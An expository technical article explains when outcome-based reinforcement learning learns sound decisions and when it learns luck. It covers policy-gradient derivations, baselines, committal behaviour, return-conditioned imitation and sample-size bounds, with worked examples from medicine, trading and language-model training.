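# When outcome-based reinforcement learning learns good judgment and when it learns luck

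## How outcomes train a policy, and where luck enters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, the result receives a numerical score, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent and low-scoring behaviour less frequent. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final outcome, such as whether the answer was right, the trade made money or the patient recovered, and not on the steps that led to it.

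The method spread among language models through mathematics and programming, where a short program can check an answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names OpenAI's o1 and the openly released DeepSeek R1 as the first models trained successfully with it. Researchers have since applied it to problems where chance affects the result. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on questions from a prediction market, and others have used stock returns and laboratory experiments. In such settings, a sound decision can turn out badly or a poor one can turn out well, but the training procedure scores decisions only by their outcomes.

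### From a final result to a change in the model

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. With a language model, the policy is the model itself. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine the probability of each possible response to a prompt. An episode is one run from a starting situation to a final result. A rollout is one response, or one sequence of actions, sampled from the policy. OpenAI's introductory *Key Concepts in RL* treats "episode" and "rollout" as synonyms. Distinguishing them helps because trainers often sample several rollouts for the same prompt, and sampling eight rollouts for one prompt is different from sampling one for each of eight prompts.

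A reward is a number that scores what happened, and the return is the total reward over an episode. An outcome reward scores only the final result, so when it is the only reward, it equals the return.

In an example from Lambert, a model has to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. It lists the primes from 2 to 19, adds them up and answers 77. A checking program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1. In the simplest scheme, any other answer gets 0. The program does not check how the model reached its answer. Training repeatedly samples several answers to many questions and shifts the parameters towards the correct ones, often reusing the same questions.

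How far to shift them depends on the expected return. Suppose the model currently answers this question correctly in 60% of its responses. The value of the situation, meaning the expected return under the current policy, is then 0.6. An action's advantage is its expected return minus that value. If the whole response counts as one action, a response that ends in 77 has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and one that ends in any other number has an advantage of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

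The training procedure does not know these figures and has to estimate them. It subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the value, from the return, and uses the difference to set the size and sign of the update:

change in the parameters ∝ (return − baseline) × (direction that makes the action more probable)

Without a baseline, a correct response would get a push of 1 and a wrong one would get none. With a baseline of 0.6, the update makes the correct response more probable and the wrong one less probable. Averaged over all possible episodes, the rule moves the parameters in the direction that increases expected return fastest, which researchers call the policy gradient.

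The procedure runs the policy and observes the reward at the end. It doesn't need to know how the world produces that reward, so the same method can serve for arithmetic, trading and medicine. This generality has a drawback. In *The Policy of Truth*, Recht accepts that the gradient estimate is right on average but still calls the method a bad algorithm, because it needs an "absurd number of samples". A laboratory can use more computing time to generate more responses to arithmetic problems, but it mostly cannot get more hires or patients that way.

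### Three parts of a return

When chance affects the result, the return of an episode mixes three things:

realized return = value of the situation + advantage of the action + luck

The first two terms add up to the expected return from the action taken in that situation. Luck is the realized return minus that expected return.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive a decomposition of this kind by treating the randomness of the world as the moves of a second, imaginary player called nature. They open with the example of a lottery in which two people each pick their favourite numbers and one wins a million dollars. The winner's choice did lead to the prize, in the sense that other numbers would have lost, but both choices had the same expected return, so the whole difference between the two results is attributed to nature.

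Pan and Schölkopf add up the advantages of all the actions in an episode, so the policy's later choices count as skill. When evaluating a single early decision, however, whatever those later choices add to or subtract from the outcome counts as luck, because the policy had not yet made them. Everything else the early decision did not determine also counts as luck. The two methods give the same result when an episode has only one action.

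As a running example, suppose a policy repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two treatments for the same complaint. Option A succeeds with probability 0.55 and option B with probability 0.50. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At the start the policy picks each option half the time, so the value of the situation is 0.525, and the advantages are +0.025 for A and −0.025 for B.

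| Action and result | Chance of the result, given the action | Value | Advantage | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 55% | 0.525 | +0.025 | +0.45 | 1 |
| A fails | 45% | 0.525 | +0.025 | −0.55 | 0 |
| B succeeds | 50% | 0.525 | −0.025 | +0.50 | 1 |
| B fails | 50% | 0.525 | −0.025 | −0.50 | 0 |

In every row the luck is at least 18 times as large as the advantage, and the baseline does not remove it. Subtracting the baseline of 0.525 from the return leaves advantage plus luck, which is +0.475 after any success and −0.525 after any failure, whichever option the policy chose. An update pushes the policy the wrong way whenever A fails or B succeeds, which happens in 47.5% of episodes if the policy chooses A and B equally often.

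Luck is the difference between an outcome and the mean outcome of the action taken, so it averages zero for each action. Action A succeeds 55% of the time, with luck of +0.45 for each success and −0.55 for each failure, and these cancel exactly on average. But a training run contains only some of the possible episodes, so its luck may not cancel. Ten trials of A can't cancel exactly, because that would take five and a half successes. Twenty trials cancel only if exactly eleven succeed, which happens about 18% of the time. Otherwise, the updates carry the remaining luck into the policy as if it were a property of the action.

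With one trial of each option, the leftover luck almost entirely decides which does better. A succeeds while B fails with probability 0.55 × 0.50, or 27.5%. B succeeds while A fails with probability 0.50 × 0.45, or 22.5%. They tie in the other half of cases. So when the results differ, the worse option comes out ahead 45% of the time, and it takes hundreds of trials to tell the two apart with any reliability.

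### Good judgment

For training purposes, good judgment means choosing the action with the higher expected return, given what could be known at the time. If that action is A, then choosing A is good judgment and choosing B is bad judgment, whether or not the choice succeeds. A policy that succeeds by choosing B was lucky.

People find it hard not to judge a decision by its result instead of by the information available when someone made it. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a study of AI agents that write themselves notes after each run, calls this error outcome bias, a term it takes from the decision researchers Baron and Hershey (1988). *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on how to measure the quality of decisions, objects to scoring them by results except under strong assumptions, including that the decision maker has enough information to learn the true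 probabilities.

Every update in outcome-based training is subject to outcome bias, because it reinforces actions according to their results. Over enough episodes these errors cancel out. The average return of an action approaches its expected return, so a policy that follows the averages learns good judgment even though no single result is a reliable measure of an action's quality. This depends on having enough episodes and on those episodes being comparable with one another.

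The clause about what could be known means that luck includes facts already fixed but hidden from the decision maker, as well as coin flips still to come. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Alice has just moved to a new city and joins a soccer game with children she has never met. She plays rather badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. A plain policy-gradient update makes everything Alice did during the game more likely. Megan was a strong player before the game began, but Alice could not have known it. Given what Alice knew, her team had about an even chance of winning, so an ordinary baseline would sit at that level and her actions would still get credit for the win.

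### Fixed answers and chance outcomes

The prime-number problem has no luck of this kind. The sum is always 77, and the same response always gets the same reward. Pan and Schölkopf's term for nature is zero when the environment is deterministic, so rollouts differ only in which response the policy produces. That variation still matters because, as Lambert notes, estimates from a small set of rollouts are noisy, especially when rewards are only 0 or 1. But a correct response never gets a 0 by bad luck, and scoring the same response again would add no information.

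In hiring, by contrast, two candidates with the same record can perform very differently in the same job for reasons that nobody could have read in their applications. Similarly, two patients with the same chart can take the same drug and only one recovers. In such cases, the reward can be entirely accurate (the patient did recover) and still be a poor guide to whether the choice was right. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) make the same distinction in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* between answers that are deterministically right or wrong and results that anyone can verify but that remain subject to chance. Their example of the latter is a laboratory experiment in which researchers disturb a gene in living cells and see whether a particular trait changes strongly.

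Investment is perhaps the clearest case, because the reward is easy to measure. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat a market return as random noise added to a signal, the part that the model's reasoning justifies, and warn that a gain may come from luck instead of sound analysis. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to pick Chinese shares from daily news summaries. In one version, the only reward was how far the chosen shares beat the market index over the following ten days. On later months of the same market, this model earned 37.6%, against 32.6% for the untrained model. On US shares, which it had not seen in training, it earned 12.6%, against 16.9% for the untrained model. Its stated reasons also became less grounded in the evidence, and on the Chinese test the measured rate of hallucination, meaning invented claims, rose from about 2% to 23%.

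Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized recent winners. The pattern fits that conclusion, and the invented reasons are hard to explain as better analysis. But the returns alone do not prove that luck caused the poor result. The test covered four months, and the untrained model's US result had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap. The change to another country's market could also have lowered returns, since the two versions that earned extra reward for well-grounded reasoning fell below the untrained model in the US too, at 15.3% and 11.4%. Training runs on real decisions usually mix the effects of luck and other faults in a single result, which makes them hard to separate.

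### What makes luck hard to remove

If a policy could face the same choice a million times under the same conditions, luck would hardly matter. Five conditions stand in the way:

- Few episodes per situation leave too little to average, and in puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a run had only even odds of learning a rare right action when it could expect about 35 groups of attempts in which that action won.
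- High-variance returns, such as stock returns or the profits of new companies, bury a small difference between actions under a large spread of results.
- Delayed credit lets other events pile up between a decision and its result, and in a 100-step test in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), methods that could not carry credit back over the delay settled for a coin flip over a skill worth about twice as much on average.
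- Changing conditions mean that last year's episodes measured last year's odds, so collecting more of them may average away the luck and still give the wrong answer.
- Unrepeatable decisions, such as whether to hire a particular person or operate on a particular patient, yield one result for the option taken and none for the option refused.

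## What an unbiased policy gradient guarantees and what it does not

The policy-gradient estimate is unbiased, which means it is correct on average over all the samples a training run might have drawn. The proof takes a few lines, and each condition on the guarantee enters at a particular line. The proof covers only a single update. Whether a whole run ends on the better action also depends on factors such as the step size, the baseline and the kind of gradient.

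### Deriving the estimator

Ronald Williams published the estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Take the simplest case, in which the policy makes one choice per episode. Let π(a) be the probability of action a under the current parameters θ, and let q(a) be the expected return of that action. The expected return of the policy is

J = Σ π(a) q(a)

where the sum runs over all actions. The parameters affect π but not q, so the gradient of J is

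∇J = Σ ∇π(a) q(a)

A trainer cannot estimate this sum by sampling, because the terms ∇π(a) are not probabilities. The log-derivative identity solves the problem. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), so ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), and therefore

∇J = Σ π(a) q(a) ∇log π(a)

This is an average in which each action counts in proportion to how often the policy chooses it. Running the policy supplies those proportions automatically. The realized return R has mean q(a), so it can stand in for q(a), and one episode gives the estimate

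R × ∇log π(a)

An episode with many actions works the same way. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the world's probabilities for what follows them. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The world's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero and the method needs no model of the world. The gradient estimate from one episode is the return times the sum of ∇log π over the actions taken.

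Subtracting a baseline b from the return changes the average estimate by −b times

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

since the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The argument needs b to be the same for every action, or it could not move outside the sum. Suppose a trainer subtracted q(a), each action's own expected return. Only luck would be left, and luck averages zero for every action, so the average update would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

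In the running example, option A succeeds 55% of the time and option B 50%. Give the policy a single parameter θ and let p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) be the probability of choosing A. Then ∇log π is 1 − p when the policy chooses A and −p when it chooses B. The true gradient is p(1 − p) × 0.05, which is 0.0125 when p = 0.5.

| Action and result | Chance | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 0.525 |
|---|---|---|---|
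| A succeeds | 27.5% | +0.5 | +0.2375 |
| A fails | 22.5% | 0 | −0.2625 |
| B succeeds | 25% | −0.5 | −0.2375 |
| B fails | 25% | 0 | +0.2625 |
| Average | | +0.0125 | +0.0125 |

Both columns have the right average, and the baseline only narrows the spread.

### Three conditions

The episodes have to come from the current policy because the average weights each action a by π(a), its probability under that policy. Suppose the policy now chooses A half the time, but the episodes come from an older version that chose A only 20% of the time. Without a baseline, the average estimate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.50 = −0.145, which pushes the policy towards B merely because the older version chose B more often. Importance sampling restores the correct average by multiplying each episode's contribution by the ratio of its action's new probability to its old one (2.5 for A and 0.625 for B).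 The drawback is that a few episodes carry very large weights when an action was rare under the old policy.

An unbiased gradient also does not guarantee that the reward measures the intended outcome. The quantity q(a) is the expected value of the number the scoring program returns. If a hospital scores a treatment by whether the patient went home within a week, the gradient estimate is unbiased for the rate of early discharge, whether or not early discharge helps patients recover. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, can similarly change the target.

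Finally, the outcomes have to come from the world that the policy will face, which old episodes may no longer describe.

### From one update to a whole run

Even when all three conditions hold, "on average" means averaged over the possible updates from the current parameters. After one of those updates is applied, the next average is over the possible updates from the new parameters.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, start from a standard bound in optimization theory. For a step size α (also called the learning rate) and a number L that limits how sharply J curves, one update satisfies

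expected improvement ≥ (α − Lα²/2) × (length of the true gradient)² − (Lα²/2) × variance of the estimate

The noise term grows with the square of the step size, so the first term, which represents progress, is larger when the steps are small enough. But if the step size stays fixed while the gradient shrinks, the noise term can exceed the progress term, and the bound then doesn't guarantee any improvement.

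The gradient also shrinks as the policy nears always choosing one action, even if that action is the worse one. In the running example, the gradient is p(1 − p) × 0.05, which is zero whether the policy always chooses A or always chooses B. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.0005, roughly 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls convergence to a point of zero gradient an extremely weak guarantee, because every policy that always picks the same action is such a point.

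A policy that trains on its own episodes also changes how often it tries each action, which can make early luck harder to correct. In a clinical trial that assigns patients to A or B by coin toss, a lucky streak for B distorts the estimate for a while, but about half of the later patients still receive A and the estimate recovers. For a policy trained with no baseline and a step size of 2, however, a success for B in the first episode cuts the probability of A from 50% to 27%, and a second success cuts it to 18%. B's failures earn a return of 0, so they don't change the policy. Because the policy now tries A less often, it gathers evidence in A's favour more slowly. Chung and colleagues describe this as a vicious cycle, in which bad updates lead to worse policies, which lead to worse updates.

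### Runs that settle on the worse option

Chung and colleagues demonstrated the cycle in a problem where one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, so the only randomness is in which option the policy samples. They ran training 100 times, for 200 steps each, at three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the zero-reward option rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

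Two features of the set-up matter. The first is its use of the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update so that its effect on the probabilities does not depend on how the parameters encode them. In this problem, the plain update after sampling an option contains a factor of one minus that option's probability, so it shrinks as the policy becomes certain of that option. The natural version divides this factor out, so a policy that is already 99% sure of an option keeps taking full-sized steps towards it.

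The second feature is the baseline, which Chung and colleagues set to −1. Since both returns exceed −1, whichever option the policy samples becomes more likely, even the one with a return of 0. They call this committal behaviour. It happens here because the baseline is badly chosen. They say that with any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, sampling the worse option makes it less likely, and the policy converges on the better one.

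Their Proposition 1 covers every negative baseline and every fixed step size in this problem. There is always a positive probability that the policy picks the worse option forever. If the policy starts at even odds or worse, that probability is at least

(1 − e^θ₀) × (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

where θ₀ is the starting parameter. For a policy that starts with a 27% chance of choosing the better option (θ₀ = −1), a step size of 0.5 and a baseline of −1, the bound is 38%. Multiplying out the probabilities step by step gives about 48%. Almost half of such runs would never once try the option that pays.

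The baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates can also fail. Chung and colleagues used it with the natural gradient on a second problem, where three options give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and the policy starts with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 87.5%. When the policy mostly picks the option with reward 0, this baseline can lie below 0.7, so sampling the middle option reinforces it. They prove that, with positive probability, the policy commits to the middle option before it has found the best one. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 produces noisier updates, but it raises the probability of the best option at every step, whichever option the policy samples, and the policy reaches the best option with probability 1.

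The proof shows that lower variance does not always make a training run safer. It is less useful in practice, because placing a baseline between the best and second-best returns requires already knowing roughly what those returns are. In the same experiments, training with the ordinary value baseline also reached the best option, though sometimes slowly.

Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with many steps, a grid of four rooms where the best goal lay in the farthest room and two poorer goals lay on the way. They compared baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline, which give equal variance. With low baselines, the policy often settled early on a poor route, and with the lowest one it reached no goal. They calculated the expected returns exactly, so luck in the outcomes played no part in this failure either, though real outcomes would add it.

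### How quickly a policy may commit

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures committal behaviour by supposing that the policy samples one action at every step and calculating how fast the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks. If it shrinks like 1/t^k after t steps, the committal rate is k. The paper proves that a method is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

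A short calculation shows why 1 is the limit. Suppose the chance of trying another action at step t is 1/(t + 1). The chance of not trying one in the first n steps is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which equals 1/(n + 1). This falls to zero as n grows, so the policy will eventually try another action. If the chance at step t is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the product approaches 1/2, and half of all runs never leave the first action.

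The plain gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. The natural gradient's rate is infinite, because the probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially. This reverses the two methods' ranking under exact gradients, where both reach the best action but the natural gradient gets there exponentially faster.

Mei and colleagues prove that the trade-off is general for methods that treat the best action and at least one worse action alike in this respect. Such a method can either be certain to reach the best action, with a shortfall that shrinks no faster than 1/t, or converge faster with some probability of never reaching it. They use this result to explain why the results of practical methods vary so much between random seeds. PPO, one of the most widely used policy-gradient methods, descends from the natural gradient, but the theorems do not cover it.

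As one remedy, Mei and colleagues propose training several times and keeping the best run. If each run failed 22% of the time, as in the worst case of Chung and colleagues, five independent runs would all fail about once in 2,000 attempts. But Mei and colleagues assume that the trainer sees rewards without noise. When outcomes involve luck, the trainer has to compare the five runs by noisy averages, and the run that scores best may be the luckiest one.

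A better baseline can also solve this problem. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient reaches the best action, even with noisy rewards, if its baseline is the true value and its step size follows a particular rule. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which can grow without limit with or without it. However, the step-size rule uses the true expected return of the sampled action, which is what has to be learned.

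Chung and colleagues also suggest breaking the cycle by changing how actions are sampled. If a separate rule chooses the actions and keeps trying every option often enough, and importance weights correct for the difference between that rule and the policy, the natural gradient converges on the best option with any bounded baseline. The smallest probability the rule gives any option must fall more slowly than 1/√t. This is easy to arrange with two treatments in a simulator, harder to justify with patients, and impossible with every response a language model could write.

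### The plain gradient does reach the best option

The plain gradient needs none of these repairs, at least in the long run. Mei, Zhong and colleagues studied it in a bandit problem, where the policy chooses repeatedly from the same fixed set of options. Each choice earns a random reward, so their result covers luck in the outcomes. They proved that the policy converges on the best option with probability 1 if the step size is constant and small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025), a sequel by Mei and other colleagues, extended the result to any constant step size.

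The proof relies on the fading factor, which shrinks the updates from sampling an action as that action's probability approaches 1. The probability therefore cannot approach 1 fast enough for the policy to stop sampling all other actions, so the policy samples at least two actions infinitely often. The proof then splits each parameter's movement into progress, the sum of the average updates, and noise, the sum of the deviations from those averages. Over an unlimited run, progress grows faster than noise. If the policy sampled the best action only finitely often, the parameters would have to behave in two incompatible ways, so it must sample the best action infinitely often.

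This addresses the failures above, since a lucky streak for B can't permanently trap a plain-gradient policy in a two-option problem. The theorem assumes that no two options have exactly the same expected return, that rewards are bounded and that each option has its own parameter. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends it to options that share parameters through a linear formula, under conditions on the features that describe them. Neither result comes close to covering neural networks. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning has no guarantee of reaching the best policy outside settings small enough to list in a table, and that runs can end on worse policies "without diagnostic indication".

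### Why the limit says little about a finite run

The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes, so a run of a million steps may end long before it converges. *Small steps no more* gives an example with four options whose mean rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The standard deviation is only 0.1, so they are much easier to tell apart than A and B. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly found the best option. At 100, one run in ten was still stuck on a worse option after a million steps, and at 1,000, three were. Another run at 100 escaped after a long stretch with almost no progress.

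In the running example, suppose early luck has pushed the probability of A down to 1%, and the step size is 0.1. If every later update equalled its average exactly, the policy would need about 21,600 episodes to get back to 50%, and nearly half of those would be needed just to get from 1% to 2%.

A low initial probability of choosing the best option can slow learning, just as bad luck can. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that in some problems the expected shortfall stays at or above 90% of the gap between the two best options for a time inversely proportional to that initial probability. In their small-step result, the shortfall is at most C/t after t steps, but C depends on the lowest probability that the best option reaches during the run, which nobody knows beforehand.

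Very small steps avoid the traps, but learning still takes a long time. Mei, Zhong and colleagues guarantee steady expected improvement for a step size that depends on the square of the gap between the options. For A and B, that step size is about 0.00002, and moving the probability of A from 50% to 73% then takes about two million episodes on average.

Policy gradient may need a much smaller step size when there are more than two options. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies a continuous-time version of the problem and measures regret, the total return lost by not always choosing the best option. With two options, a step size just below the gap between them keeps regret growth logarithmic. With more options, the safe step size can be as small as the square of the gap. For a gap of 0.05, that is 0.0025 instead of 0.05, ignoring constant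 factors.

Lattimore's bad case has two good options that are nearly equal and many poor ones. As the policy quickly learns to avoid the poor options, their probability shifts to the two good ones. Unless the step size is tiny, the split is uneven, and which good option gets more is effectively random. By the time the policy has all but stopped choosing the poor options, one good option has nearly all the probability, and it may be the slightly worse one. If it is, the policy loses a little in almost every episode from then on, and regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

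A language model that answers an open-ended question is in a similar position, with many poor responses and a few good ones that differ slightly. The comparison is inexact because responses share parameters, but it suggests that a run may improve quickly by abandoning poor responses and then settle on one of the good ones by luck.

The need for small steps also appears when updates are discrete rather than continuous. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), also by Lattimore, proves a finite-run bound for this setting, again with a step size that shrinks with the square of the smallest gap. Lattimore calls this requirement disappointing. A trainer doesn't know the gap in advance, so they can't tell whether a given step size is small enough.

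### Weighting episodes and copying winners

A trainer can avoid the policy gradient by collecting past episodes, labeling each with its return, and teaching a model to predict which action came before a given return. The trainer then specifies a high return and takes the action the model predicts. Decision Transformer, published in 2021, works this way. It needs no baseline and no new episodes, and it does well in tasks where the same actions always give the same result.

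Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show why conditioning a policy on a target return fails when outcomes involve chance. In their gambling example, the past episodes contain three actions in equal numbers. The safe action always pays 1. Only one of the two gambles ever pays 1, and it does so half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. A model asked for a return of 1 imitates the episodes that paid 1. Two-thirds of those took the safe action and one-third took the gamble, so the model gambles a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, whereas always taking the safe action would return 1.

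More data does not help, because the model has learned the proportions correctly. The problem comes from selecting episodes by their return, which removes every episode in which the gamble lost. The policy gradient keeps those episodes and weights them by how much they lost, so on average it weights the gamble by −2.5 and the safe action by +1.

Paster and colleagues found the same in a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The return-conditioned model won 57% of games at its best setting, and using all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the result.

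"You Can't Count on Luck" also proves when conditioning on a result is safe: knowing the result must not change the odds of what the world does next, given everything that has happened so far. A return of 1 breaks this rule because it reveals that the gamble won. The paper's method, ESPER, groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group does not change those odds. It then labels each episode with its group's average return, which averages out the luck and so estimates the expected return. ESPER won 81% of the 2048 games and always chose the safe action in the gambling example.

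Copying winners is sometimes sound, and the conditions for it are common in language-model training. When rewards are only 0 or 1 and the episodes come from the current policy, one small step towards imitating the successes is the same as a REINFORCE step without a baseline, because successes get weight 1 and failures get weight 0. The two methods differ when a trainer keeps copying a fixed set of records until the policy matches the successes in it. If those records contain A and B equally often, A accounts for 0.55/(0.55 + 0.50) of the successes, so the trained policy chooses A 52.4% of the time, however many records there are. To raise that share, the trainer has to collect new episodes with the new policy and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing A by 1.1, so with unlimited data it takes 24 rounds to pass 90%.

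When rewards can take more than two values, even repeatedly copying winners optimizes the wrong objective. It raises the probability of reaching the threshold that defines a winner, regardless of how low the reward falls otherwise. A trade with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 would displace one with a 98% chance of gaining 1 and a 2% chance of breaking even.

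## Estimating how many episodes a decision needs

A trainer can estimate before training whether the available outcomes could reveal which action is better. The calculation is the one medical researchers use to plan a trial:

1. State the smallest difference in expected return that would matter.
2. Estimate the noise, meaning the spread of returns when the policy takes the same action in comparable situations.
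3. Compute how many episodes would reliably reveal that difference.
4. Compare the result with the number of episodes available.

### The calculation for two options

The trainer doesn't know the true difference, so they first decide how large a difference would be worth finding. For example, a hospital might decide that five more recoveries per hundred patients would justify changing its treatment.

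For rewards of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it never exceeds 0.25. For other returns, estimating the variance requires a pilot sample. If returns are roughly normal, 30 episodes of one action give the standard deviation to within about 13%. The required number of episodes is proportional to the variance, so the pilot gives it to within about 26%. A pilot can badly underestimate the variance when rare, extreme returns account for most of it.

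The number of trials per option is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of A + variance of B) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference from the first step. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a difference of Δ. For options A and B in the running example, n is 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.05², or about 1,560 trials per option.

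| Success rates | Difference | Trials per option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.20 | 90 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 385 |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.05 | 1,560 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.01 | 39,200 |

The number of trials needed depends only on the ratio of the noise to the difference between the options' average returns. If the standard deviation of the returns is ten times that difference, each option needs about 1,570 trials, whether the returns are measured in dollars or days of illness.

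A trainer who has to pick one option and loses nothing by switching may not need a formal test. After 100 trials of each option, picking the one that is ahead is wrong about 24% of the time. B leads in 22% of cases, and the two tie in another 4%. The error rate falls to 5% at about 540 trials per option and to 0.3% at 1,560.

Small samples also exaggerate the difference between options. With 100 trials per option, a difference must be at least 14 percentage points to pass the 5% test. Any result that passes therefore either overstates A's true advantage almost threefold or favours the wrong option.

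These figures are for a policy that tries both options equally often, which takes about 3,120 episodes in total. The total rises to about 16,400 if the policy chooses A only 5% of the time, and to about 78,500 if it chooses A only 1% of the time.

A clinic that sees 500 suitable patients a year would need more than six years to collect the 3,120 outcomes needed to detect a five-point difference. With one year's patients, split evenly, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 12.5 points or more. The clinic can pool its results with other clinics or settle for detecting large differences.

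### A lower limit for every algorithm

A better algorithm can use the outcomes more efficiently, but there is a limit. Suppose the clinic knows that its established treatment succeeds 52.5% of the time and that a new one succeeds either 50% or 55% of the time. An algorithm sees n results from the new treatment and then chooses between the two treatments.

Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of results x if the new treatment's rate is 0.50, and Q(x) its probability if the rate is 0.55. Whichever treatment the algorithm chooses after seeing x, the choice is wrong under one of the two rates. The algorithm's error probabilities under the two rates therefore add up to at least Σ min(P(x), Q(x)), summed over all possible sequences.

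The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P ln(P/Q), measures how much evidence the results carry on average for P over Q when P is true. Two standard inequalities connect it to the errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ √(PQ))² ≤ Σ min(P, Q) × Σ max(P, Q) ≤ 2 Σ min(P, Q)

and by Jensen's inequality,

(Σ √(PQ))² ≥ e^(−D)

Together they give the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

sum of the two error probabilities ≥ ½ e^(−D)

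The evidence from independent trials adds up, so D is n times the divergence for one trial:

D = n × [0.5 ln(0.50/0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.45)] ≈ 0.00503 n

If each error probability is at most 5%, their sum is at most 0.10, so e^(−D) is at most 0.2. Then n must be at least ln 5 / 0.00503, or about 320 trials.

The proof makes no assumption about how the algorithm works, so it applies to a policy gradient with any baseline or critic, and also to a statistician analyzing the results. The same lower limit applies to the expected number of trials when an algorithm decides when to stop based on the results so far. The best rule with a fixed number of trials adopts the new treatment if it succeeds more than 52.5% of the time. This rule needs about 1,080 trials, somewhat more than the limit.

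For success rates near one half, the divergence per trial is about 2Δ². If each error may be at most δ, the limit becomes

n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / (2Δ²)

Up to constant factors, this limit is log(1/δ)/Δ². It grows more slowly as the permitted error δ shrinks than as the difference Δ shrinks. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the limit by 2.4, while halving Δ multiplies it by four.

With N options, one of which is better than the rest by ε, the number of episodes needed grows to about N/ε². The algorithm has to test every option because results from one give no information about the others. The number also grows in proportion to the number of separate situations. If a clinic treats 20 kinds of patient and learns about each kind separately, the 3,120 episodes for A and B become 62,400.

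### One reward for a sequence of decisions

Many episodes contain a series of decisions and a single reward at the end. Let H be the number of decisions per episode, S the number of situations and A the number of actions in each situation. Even when a learner sees a reward after every decision, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) puts the unavoidable regret over T decisions at about √(H²SAT). K episodes contain HK decisions, so if the total return can be as large as H, reducing the average regret per episode to ε takes about SAH³/ε² episodes.

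A learner that sees only an episode's total reward can still work out what each step contributed. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, treat each episode as an equation. The unknowns are the average rewards of the situation–action pairs, and the coefficients are how often the episode visited each pair. The right-hand side is the total reward, which is noisy. With enough varied episodes, least squares recovers the unknowns. In an unfamiliar environment, their guarantee requires about S⁴A³H³/ε² episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, reduced this to about SAH³/ε² for long runs, which matches the benchmark for step rewards apart from logarithmic factors.

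The method depends on a record of what the policy did. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) proves that a learner that sees the total but not the situations and actions needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. It also matters that rewards stay stable between episodes. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) covers the case where an adversary can change the losses from episode to episode. In that case, a learner that sees only totals has a best achievable regret H times as large, and so needs about H² times as many episodes.

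Real problems rarely have a short list of situations. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for large or infinite sets of situations, where the learner relies on models that generalize. With the total return scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about

C_cov × H³ / ε²

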